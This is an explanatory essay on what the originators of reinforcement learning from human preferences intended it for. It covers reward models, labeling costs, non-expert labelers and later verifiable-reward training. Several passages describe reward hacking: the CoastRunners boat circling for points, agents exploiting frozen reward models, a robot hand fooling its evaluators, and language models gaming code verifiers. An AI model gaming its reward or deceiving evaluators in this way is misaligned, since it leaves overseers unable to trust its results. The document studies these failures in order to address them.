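# What the originators of reinforcement learning from human preferences said it was for, 2017 to 2020

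## The documents, their authors and the method they share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning system on people's judgements of what it produces. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and a second network, the policy, learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the systems that rely on RLHF. The researchers who built the method started in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots. The evidence for what they wanted from it is a small set of papers and blog posts, plus a little that one of them wrote later.

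### The record

In June 2017 researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Each laboratory also published a blog post. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) came first, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) followed a day later.

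After the work on games, overlapping groups of authors published four papers in 2018, most of them about supervising systems more capable than those available at the time. By 2019 the work had moved to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and a companion post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), presented the same experiments to a wider public. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. It also had a companion post, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

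| Date | Kind of document | Authors | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Research paper, Christiano and colleagues | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 12 June 2017 | Blog post, Leike and colleagues | Leike, Martic, Legg | DeepMind |
| 13 June 2017 | Blog post, OpenAI | Amodei, Christiano, Ray | OpenAI |
| 2018 | Research paper on Atari games, with demonstrations added | Ibarz, Leike, Pohlen, Irving, Legg, Amodei | People from both laboratories |
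| 2018 | Research agenda on reward modelling | Leike, Krueger, Everitt, Martic, Maini, Legg | DeepMind (Leike, Martic, Legg) |
| 2018 | Research paper on amplification | Christiano, Shlegeris, Amodei | OpenAI (Christiano, Amodei) |
| 2018 | Research paper on debate | Irving and others | OpenAI (Irving) |
| September 2019 | Research paper, Ziegler and colleagues | Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano, Irving | OpenAI |
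| 19 September 2019 | Blog post, OpenAI | The same eight | OpenAI |
| September 2020 | Research paper, Stiennon and colleagues | Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Lowe, Voss, Radford, Amodei, Christiano | OpenAI |
| September 2020 | Blog post, OpenAI | No separate byline | OpenAI |

Only two people, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-wrote all three of the papers from 2017, 2019 and 2020. Nobody from DeepMind co-wrote the two on language. So when the later documents repeat an aim from the earlier ones, that may be more because these two people still held it than because OpenAI and DeepMind agreed on it. The record also leans toward safety reasons, as one would expect, since the 2017 work came from the safety teams at both laboratories (OpenAI ended its post by inviting applications to its own). The documents contain much less about what the managers who paid for the work hoped to get from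 it.

### Reinforcement learning without a written reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The reward might be the score in an Atari game, or a formula over distances, positions and speeds in a simulated robotics task. Either way, a programmer has written a rule, called the reward function, that turns behaviour into a number.

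Lambert and colleagues trace the word "reward" to the study of animal conditioning and much of the mathematics to control theory, where engineers could usually define success, for example as using the least energy. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) drops the assumption that success can be defined this way. Its environment supplies no reward. Instead, a human overseer compares two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and the agent's goal is to produce behaviour the overseer prefers while asking as few questions as possible.

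Nobody could sit and score an agent through the thousands of hours of play that deep RL (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) needs, so Christiano and colleagues had a network learn to stand in for the person. They called it the reward predictor; "reward model" is the usual name now. Three processes then run at once:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation. An ordinary RL algorithm updates it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
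2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, out of that behaviour and sends them to a person. The person answers that the left is better, that the right is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. The reward model refits itself to all the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions become the policy's reward.

The first process sends behaviour to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends an updated reward back to the first. The processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is learning to maximise it. For this reason, the paper uses RL algorithms known to cope with a changing reward.

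The reward model was an ensemble, by default three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The program gave priority to pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. The authors called this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it made results worse. They also made human judgement the agent's only guidance about the goal. Standard robot simulations stop when the robot falls over, which can teach an agent that falling is bad, so the authors removed such endings. They hid lost lives from the Atari agents for the same reason. They also dropped the usual penalty on large torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

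### From a choice to a number

A comparison gives an order, and RL needs a quantity. The bridge is an old statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry (1952). Let R1 be the predicted reward summed over every step of clip 1, and R2 the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same result. The reward's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the authors rescaled the predictions to average zero before passing them to the policy. They compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats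 the other.

Training pushes the predicted probabilities towards the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and training leaves out comparisons that the person marks "can't tell".

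People also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. The plain formula doesn't allow for this, since its probability approaches certainty as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71. This has little effect here but a large one at the extremes, because no probability can now rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05. If the gap between the clips is 10 and a person presses the wrong button, the penalty is about 10 under the plain formula but about 3 with the allowance, so the mistake does far less damage to what the model has learned from everyone else.

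The formula survived the move to text nearly intact. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers (the people paid to compare) four texts at a time, so four terms stand below the line where there had been two. Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs. Both groups started from a language model that could already write, and both added a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. For a text y written in response to x, the policy collects

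reward = r(x, y) − β × log( policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y )

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how strictly the rule applies. If the policy has come to give some text twice its original probability, producing that text costs 0.69β. The timing changed too. Stiennon and colleagues no longer ran everything at once; they sent out large batches of comparisons, retrained, and sent out more.

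### What the authors did not claim to have invented

Researchers had studied how to learn a goal from human comparisons before 2017. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites work on RL from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011 and says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's tasks had about four degrees of freedom, and his group could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. The 2017 paper's robot tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, and its Atari tasks had no such features. Akrour's group also asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano's group used short clips instead, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

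They credited Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012) for the way of putting questions to people, although the "human" answers in that work came from a statistical model. They cited Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues for the general theory of learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. They also acknowledged a separate line of work in which a trainer rates the agent directly. Its best-known example, TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone (2009), also learns a model of the human's reward, though in much simpler settings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), TAMER treats a rating as a judgment of how good the action is in the long run, while a later system, COACH, treats it as a judgment of how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do.

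*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) claims to "scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning" and to learn much more complex behaviour with it. OpenAI likewise told the public that others had explored the idea and that this team had made it work on harder tasks. Any account of what the method was for has to fit this claim about scale and cost, because the general aim of teaching machines through preferences was older and more widely shared.

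The name "RLHF" also came later, so applying it to the work of 2017 to 2020 is convenient but retrospective. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which Akrour's group and Weiwei Cheng's introduced independently in 2011. They treat "RLHF" as a later alternative, citing papers from 2021 and 2022. They also say the 2017 paper used the older term, although its body mostly refers to "human preferences" and "human feedback". The 2019 paper uses "reward learning". The current name was in print by December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and cited the 2017 paper for it. Informal uses may well be older. Askell's co-authors at Anthropic included Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the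 2017 paper.

### Four kinds of evidence about purpose

The firmest evidence of the method's purpose is a list of requirements from Christiano and colleagues. They wanted a method that handles tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, that non-experts can use, that scales to large problems, and that uses little of people's time. Each requirement is specific enough that the method could fail to meet it, and a reader can match each one to a part of the design and to a result. However, the list describes an adequate tool without explaining why anyone wants it.

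The openings of the papers and most of the text of the blog posts explain why the work was done. These explanations were written at the time, and they were tailored to their audiences. In the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues said they were interested in language tasks where training data are lacking and automatic scores are poor proxies (measurable stand-ins) for the real goal. In the blog post on the same experiments, under the same eight names, OpenAI said the aim was to bring "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'". Both can be true, and the paper's abstract does mention safety, but someone who had read only the paper would have a different idea of the project from someone who had read only the blog post.

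Broader-impact statements are a third source, though only the 2020 paper among the three main ones has one. Stiennon and colleagues used it to describe good consequences, such as recommendations that serve people better, and bad ones, such as manipulation and lost jobs. They wrote in the introduction that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated the methods "in part", but in the impact statement that the research was "primarily" motivated by the benefits of aligning algorithms with their designers' preferences. These sentences do not conflict, because those benefits include near-term ones such as less click-bait, but quoting only one of them could overstate or understate the long-term aim. The experiments do not test the forecasts in the impact statement, so it is better evidence of what Stiennon and colleagues hoped and feared than of what the method could do.

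The last document is a recollection by Christiano, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 January 2023. It sets out his "basic justification for working on RLHF in 2017-2020", which he said he still stood behind. He was writing less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, partly to answer people who thought the research had done more harm than good. In those conditions, people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. The post can still supply reasons and plans that never appeared in a paper, but only Christiano's own, and the 2017 paper had five other authors.

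## Giving machines goals that nobody can write as code

Christiano and colleagues wrote at the start of the 2017 paper that deep RL had succeeded in domains with a well-specified reward function, but that many tasks lack one. The paper's two examples are getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to express "the table is clean" in those terms. A programmer could write a simple formula that roughly captures the idea, but the robot will then often find behaviour that scores well on the formula without doing what the programmer wanted.

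*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) says that a way round the difficulty of designing rewards would open many more tasks to deep RL. It also says that this difficulty "underlies recent concerns" about misalignment, a mismatch between what people value and what their RL systems pursue. For those concerns it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Scientific American* (2016), and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). If people could communicate their actual objectives to agents, the paper says, it would be a significant step towards addressing them. The paper's opening doesn't rank usefulness and safety, but the blog posts lean towards safety. OpenAI's post begins with "building safe AI systems", and both laboratories warned, in almost the same words,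 that getting a goal a bit wrong can lead to undesirable or even dangerous behaviour.

### How a simple reward goes wrong

*Concrete Problems*, which Amodei and Christiano had also co-written, uses the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designer rewards it only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't account for vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. If the designer rewards bleach use because good cleaning usually involves a lot of bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This last case illustrates Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

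Amodei and colleagues thought such failures had general causes, such as a robot's partial view of the office, that make it hard even for a careful designer to choose the right objective. They also thought it more productive to discuss accidents with ordinary machine learning than to speculate about superintelligent agents with the wrong goal. The 2017 paper cites both them and Bostrom without taking a side on this.

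*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Amodei, gives a real example. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect good racing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

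DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it can start learning before it reaches the goal. Shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged if each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. Under such a reward, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out. But the CoastRunners targets kept reappearing, so the boat earned more reward on every lap and circling became the best strategy. The fault was in the reward, since the learning algorithm had correctly maximized it.

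Clark and Amodei listed human feedback among the possible remedies, and thought that a very small amount might have stopped the circling. They also listed imitation. Most people would try to finish the course, so an agent that copied them would do the same. The boat race illustrates well why a simple reward is risky, but it is a weak argument for learning from comparisons in particular, because plenty of people can demonstrate how to steer round a course.

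### Recognising without demonstrating

Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for their method, three of which concern non-expert users, large problems and economy with feedback. The first requirement bears most directly on goals that nobody can write down, because it says the method should work where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Two established methods, imitation learning and inverse RL, also do without a written reward, but both need someone who can do the task. In imitation learning, an agent copies a person's demonstrations. In inverse RL, an algorithm infers from the demonstrations what reward the person seems to be pursuing, and an agent then trains on that reward. The paper gives the example of a robot that is hard to demonstrate tasks for because it has many degrees of freedom and a body very unlike a human one. Almost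 anyone can see whether a one-legged robot landed upright after a backflip, even though few people could work out the torques needed to make it do one.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The user teaches the agent what to achieve, and reinforcement learning works out how, including which of many joystick movements led to a higher score. A person demonstrating the task would need to have solved that problem already. If the output is only a yes or a no, judging it may be no easier than answering the question, although they thought the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation. They also argued that some intentions may have no simple, precise formal definition, in which case the machine has to learn the goal.

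Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games using both demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons. These agents beat pure imitation in seven of the games. In Pong and Enduro they reached superhuman scores, which even perfect copying of a person couldn't achieve. Most of the comparisons came from a program that used the game's score, not from people, so the result supports learning from comparisons more than it supports relying on human judgement.

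The same experiments showed that the first requirement is not enough, because a person can recognise good behaviour only if the agent produces some. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent has to explore a long way before anything good happens. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in these two games and needed demonstrations to produce any good behaviour.

### Tests where a score existed

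Christiano and colleagues first tested whether comparisons could convey a goal by using tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent and used it to measure the result. Eight of the tasks were simulated robotics problems, such as making a legged robot run or keeping a pendulum upright. They trained some agents on people's comparisons and others on the true reward. A third group learned from a "synthetic oracle", a program that always picks whichever of two clips has the higher hidden reward. This showed how the method performs when the judge never makes a mistake.

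With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their training tended to be less stable. A human answer was worth between half an oracle answer and a whole one, depending on the task. With 1,400 oracle answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This surprised the researchers, who guessed that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human feedback clearly beat oracle feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright.

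These results are weaker evidence about unwritable goals than they seem. All eight reward functions were simple formulas, at most quadratic, and the authors noted that a simpler way of learning the reward would have worked for these tasks alone. The contractors who did most of the labelling also had written criteria. For the one-legged robot, Hopper, they were told to judge first by the movement of the robot's centre to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. A programmer could easily turn that into code. The comparisons conveyed the goal to the agent, but somebody had already specified it in English. The human results also come from a single run per task, while the other results average five, and one of the authors labelled two of the eight tasks because time was short.

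The seven Atari games were harder, and the authors collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. They asked the contractors to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips alone often don't reveal what a game is about. Results varied a good deal:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 oracle answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary RL on the score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on oracle answers got near that level eventually, but learned more slowly.
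- On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, although they improved substantially and often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse. The clear failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around changing the colour of blocks. Agents trained on human answers never learned to beat its first level. The paper suggested that this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

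In the driving game Enduro, the aim is to overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely passes one, so it learns little from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing. The agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the score with a standard algorithm, A3C, and did about as well as one trained on the score with another, DQN. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues called the Enduro result superhuman. They also described the failures more harshly than the joint paper did, writing that on Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

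### Tests where no score existed

The earlier experiments were preparation for what the paper calls the "ultimate purpose" of human feedback, which is to solve tasks for which no reward function is available. The researchers tried three such tasks. With 900 comparisons, they trained the Hopper robot in less than an hour to do a backflip, land upright and repeat this consistently. A simulated runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. They then returned to Enduro and trained an agent to keep level with the other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons, it stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted its behavior.

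The Enduro task is perhaps the most informative, because its goal conflicts with the game's own score. An agent that maximises the score overtakes other cars, but this one drove alongside them, so it must have learned the goal from the comparisons.

The backflip comes with a comparison that the other two lack. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI reported that the team had also spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand:

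reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The first term rewards the robot for rotating backwards. The terms in brackets increase the reward when the robot is high off the ground, when its motors push hard in the direction its joints are already moving, and when it drifts backwards. The formula worked, but the authors found its flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from feedback, and the videos are the only evidence of that. The paper had said it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for these behaviours, but the same team had done so for the backflip in an afternoon. The experiment supports a smaller claim, that judging clips took less than half the time of writing a formula and produced a better-looking result.

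The authors judged the clips in all three tests themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and could probably guess which answers would help it. The paper states explicitly that they supplied the feedback for the robot's backflips, although DeepMind's post reads as though a non-expert had done so. So the tests that came closest to the first requirement did not show whether non-experts could teach such goals. The goals were also modest, and none involved cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Each fits in a short sentence, and a person can see progress towards it in a clip of a second or two.

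### What a learned reward gains over a written one

A reward model is itself a proxy, and Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a learned reward may be open to hacking if it is pathologically high along even one dimension of its input. Clark and Amodei gave a similar warning in the boat-race post, just after recommending human feedback.

Ibarz and colleagues showed the problem in practice. They took reward models from successful training runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes. The reward that the model predicted went up while the actual game score collapsed. (The 2017 team had seen a version of this in Pong, where an agent learned to rally forever.)

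Better reward models reduce the problem, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that they can remove it. A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. A reward model that is very close to what a person wants can therefore still be hackable in principle. The proof doesn't establish that a real training run will find the hack.

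The main advantage of a reward model over a hand-written reward is that it's easier to repair. When a hand-written reward fails, someone has to diagnose the fault and write a better formula, which may have its own loophole. With a reward model, people can often correct bad behaviour by voting against it when they see it. Someone comparing a burning boat in a lagoon with a boat moving along the course would pick the second without needing to know why the score had failed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When feedback continued throughout training, labelers could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared in the clips.

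People can also react to things that nobody thought to put in a formula. The 2017 instruction sheets told contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen", and a person following this would mark down a robot that broke a vase even if no one had mentioned vases. This helps only if someone sees a clip in which the vase breaks and the reward model generalizes correctly from that person's judgment.

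Human judges can bring back the boat-race mistake, though. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that their labelers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage exploration. These preferences created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Similar shaping had helped in Enduro a year earlier, so it is hard to know beforehand whether it will help or hurt.

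In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers penalised the character's death, which the Atari score doesn't do. Ibarz and colleagues treated this as misalignment between the human's reward and the true one, which is reasonable in an experiment that measures success by the score. But the argument for the method was that people's preferences matter more than whatever score happens to be available, and by that standard the labelers may have had the better reward function.

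Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) catalogued dozens of problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but agreed that it can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-specified proxies and that judgements can be easier to give than demonstrations. They considered it a fundamental limit that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. OpenAI had conceded a similar limit in its 2017 post, which described the algorithm as only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct and mentioned a robot hand that had fooled its evaluators.

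The 2017 paper closes with the long-term hope that learning from preferences will become no more difficult than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful RL systems can serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". If programmed rewards stay easier to train on, developers will tend to apply the strongest RL to goals that can be programmed. Leike, Krueger and their co-authors made the economic side explicit in 2018, when they asked that aligned agents carry no penalty in cost or performance, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones.

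### Rewards checked by program

In 2025 and 2026, much of the training of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, again used rewards that a program computes. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known example. The model R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared its maths answers with known results and ran its code against test cases. During training, without any human examples of reasoning, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

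The argument for using a program to check answers is close to the first requirement of 2017, where a person did the judging. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, says that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but one can check whether the answer is right. DeepSeek's researchers also left out learned reward models because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale RL, the weakness that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016.

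Other developers have adopted program-checked rewards on a large scale. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 verifiers (its term for code that scores a model's attempts) and about 1.2 million attempts at tasks, according to its *Mastering Agentic Techniques*. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, has also seen demand shift toward RL. One of its executives told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL was involved in more than half of the company's training work by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells this work, and the figure covers all kinds of RL, so it is only weak evidence that program-checked rewards are spreading.

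Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works where someone can write a program to check the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. These domains mostly have the kind of well-specified reward that Christiano and colleagues started from in 2017, when they sought a way to handle tasks without one. The guide describes the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's key advantage, and says the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct. That is a large exception, though. A program also computed the score in CoastRunners, presumably without error, and the agent still drove its boat in circles instead of finishing the race.

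Checks on code have the same gap. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a correct program must pass every public test, but a program that passes them all can still be wrong. A failed test is good evidence of a fault. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in such checks, cites Helff and colleagues' "LLMs gaming verifiers: RLVR can lead to reward hacking" (2026).

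Someone also has to write the checker, which raises the same problem again. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that operates software through its graphical interface. Its developers found it expensive to write tasks by hand, so they automated the work. For each task, their generator had to produce a checker that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference example of the finished task. A checker can meet both conditions and still accept a wrong result that nobody anticipated, so the developers added a second stage to find out whether each checker faithfully captures the instruction. OpenAI's researchers had not asked that question about the CoastRunners score.

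Developers still need another source of reward for work without a checkable answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a complement to RLHF, which it considers necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. NVIDIA likewise recommends RLHF for preferences that rules can't capture. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) constructs a reward from the prompt and the response when an exact reference answer is missing or insufficient.

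DeepSeek ran into this limit with R1-Zero, which did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the final R1 model, the researchers brought back learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek model, rather than a person, judged which answer in each pair was better. In the last stage of training, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which responses a judge prefers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while maths and code improved only slightly. But the researchers used the preference reward for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. Learning from preferences was still much harder for DeepSeek than learning from a programmed reward.

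## Keeping people in the training loop at a bearable cost

A program can compute a reward millions of times with almost no effort, but every human judgement takes somebody's time. Besides conveying goals that nobody can write down, Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to make human oversight undemanding enough to use on the strongest RL systems of the day. Two of their four requirements serve this aim: people without expertise should be able to teach the agent, and teaching it should take little of their time.

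### Why people could not supply the reward directly

The simplest way to train an agent on human judgement is to have a person watch it and score what it does, using those scores as the reward function. In systems built by James MacGlashan's group and Patrick Pilarski's, the agent learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for Atari games and far too expensive even for their simplest robot tasks. They trained each Atari agent on a single game for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Watching all of it at normal speed would take one person about 23 forty-hour weeks and cost about $6,700 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

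A reward model lets the agent play more without people having to watch more. The human effort depends on how many comparisons the reward model needs to learn the goal. The policy may need far more experience to learn the behaviour, but that experience takes only computing time.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced the human input needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", a factor of about a thousand, but didn't show how they calculated this. Their estimate falls between the results of two possible calculations. Comparing 50 million steps, each needing its own score, with the 5,500 comparisons they collected per game gives a factor of about 9,000. Comparing human hours, 926 against about 5, gives a factor of about 185.

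The researchers saved some of people's time through their choice of clip length. People needed a while just to understand a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, while single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same result.

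They also collected labels more often early in training. On Atari they collected 500 comparisons from an agent acting at random, then reduced the labelling rate roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. They needed good early labels because a policy trained on a bad reward model may never recover, but they still needed some later, when the agent reached new situations.

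### Thirty-six dollars of labour

Christiano and colleagues calculated the cost in a footnote to the 2017 paper. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. The machine cost about $700 a month, so they estimated the computing cost at about $25. About 5,000 labels took 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which is within the 3 to 5 seconds that contractors averaged per comparison. Five hours at the US minimum wage comes to about $36.

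From this they concluded that cutting the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the labels would save $18 of the $61 total, and the computer would still have to run for a day. This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, instructing and checking the labelers, and it assumes they earn the minimum wage, so it depends on non-experts being able to do the job. Five hours of a robotics engineer's time would have cost several times as much as the computing.

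The laboratories were less satisfied in their own posts. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues wrote that a person might have to review several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. OpenAI also promised to keep reducing it. These statements don't really contradict the footnote, because a research laboratory can easily spend $36 on an agent, but few people would sit through thousands of clips to teach a household robot one chore.

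The documents also give different figures for how much of the agent's behaviour people had to review. In the abstract on the NeurIPS conference's site, Christiano and colleagues give "about 0.1%", and Leike and colleagues use the same figure. The abstract of the arXiv version, last revised in February 2023, has "less than 1%". The later wording fits the Atari settings better, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of 50 million. For the backflip, OpenAI reported 900 judgements and about 70 hours of simulated experience. With two 1.5-second clips per judgement, the evaluator saw 45 minutes of that experience, or about 1 percent.

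A year later, Ibarz and colleagues still considered comparisons inefficient because they yielded only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. They found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. The demonstrations also let them generate some comparisons without asking anyone, by pairing a clip of the demonstrator with a clip of the early agent and marking the demonstrator's as better. But the demonstrations came from an expert game tester, so part of the saving came from no longer relying on non-expert teachers.

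### How little the labelers needed to know

The contractors in the 2017 experiments had never seen the simulated robots or the algorithm. They worked from a short written guide and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for each task. The guide told them to treat the play as average if a clip began after the game character had died, and as definitely bad if they saw the character die.

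On most Atari games, the contractors' 5,500 answers often did about as well as 3,300 from the synthetic oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and irregular hours. Irregular hours matter because the agent keeps training while nobody is labelling, so if a contractor answers a thousand questions in one sitting, they all concern whatever the agent was doing at the time. Progress on the Hopper robot was uneven because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

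Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of RL. In most games they did about as well as the oracle. They did better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to encourage promising behaviour instead of judging results. Both projects support the claim that non-experts can give useful labels once someone else has decided what they should look for. Neither project let a non-expert choose the goal, and in the 2017 work the researchers judged the backflips and other new behaviours themselves.

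### Spotting and correcting bad behaviour

Leike and colleagues gave a safety reason for keeping people involved throughout training. They wrote that because the agent learns in rounds, a person can "spot and correct any undesired behaviours", which they called a crucial part of any safety system. The person corrects the agent by voting against clips that show the bad behaviour.

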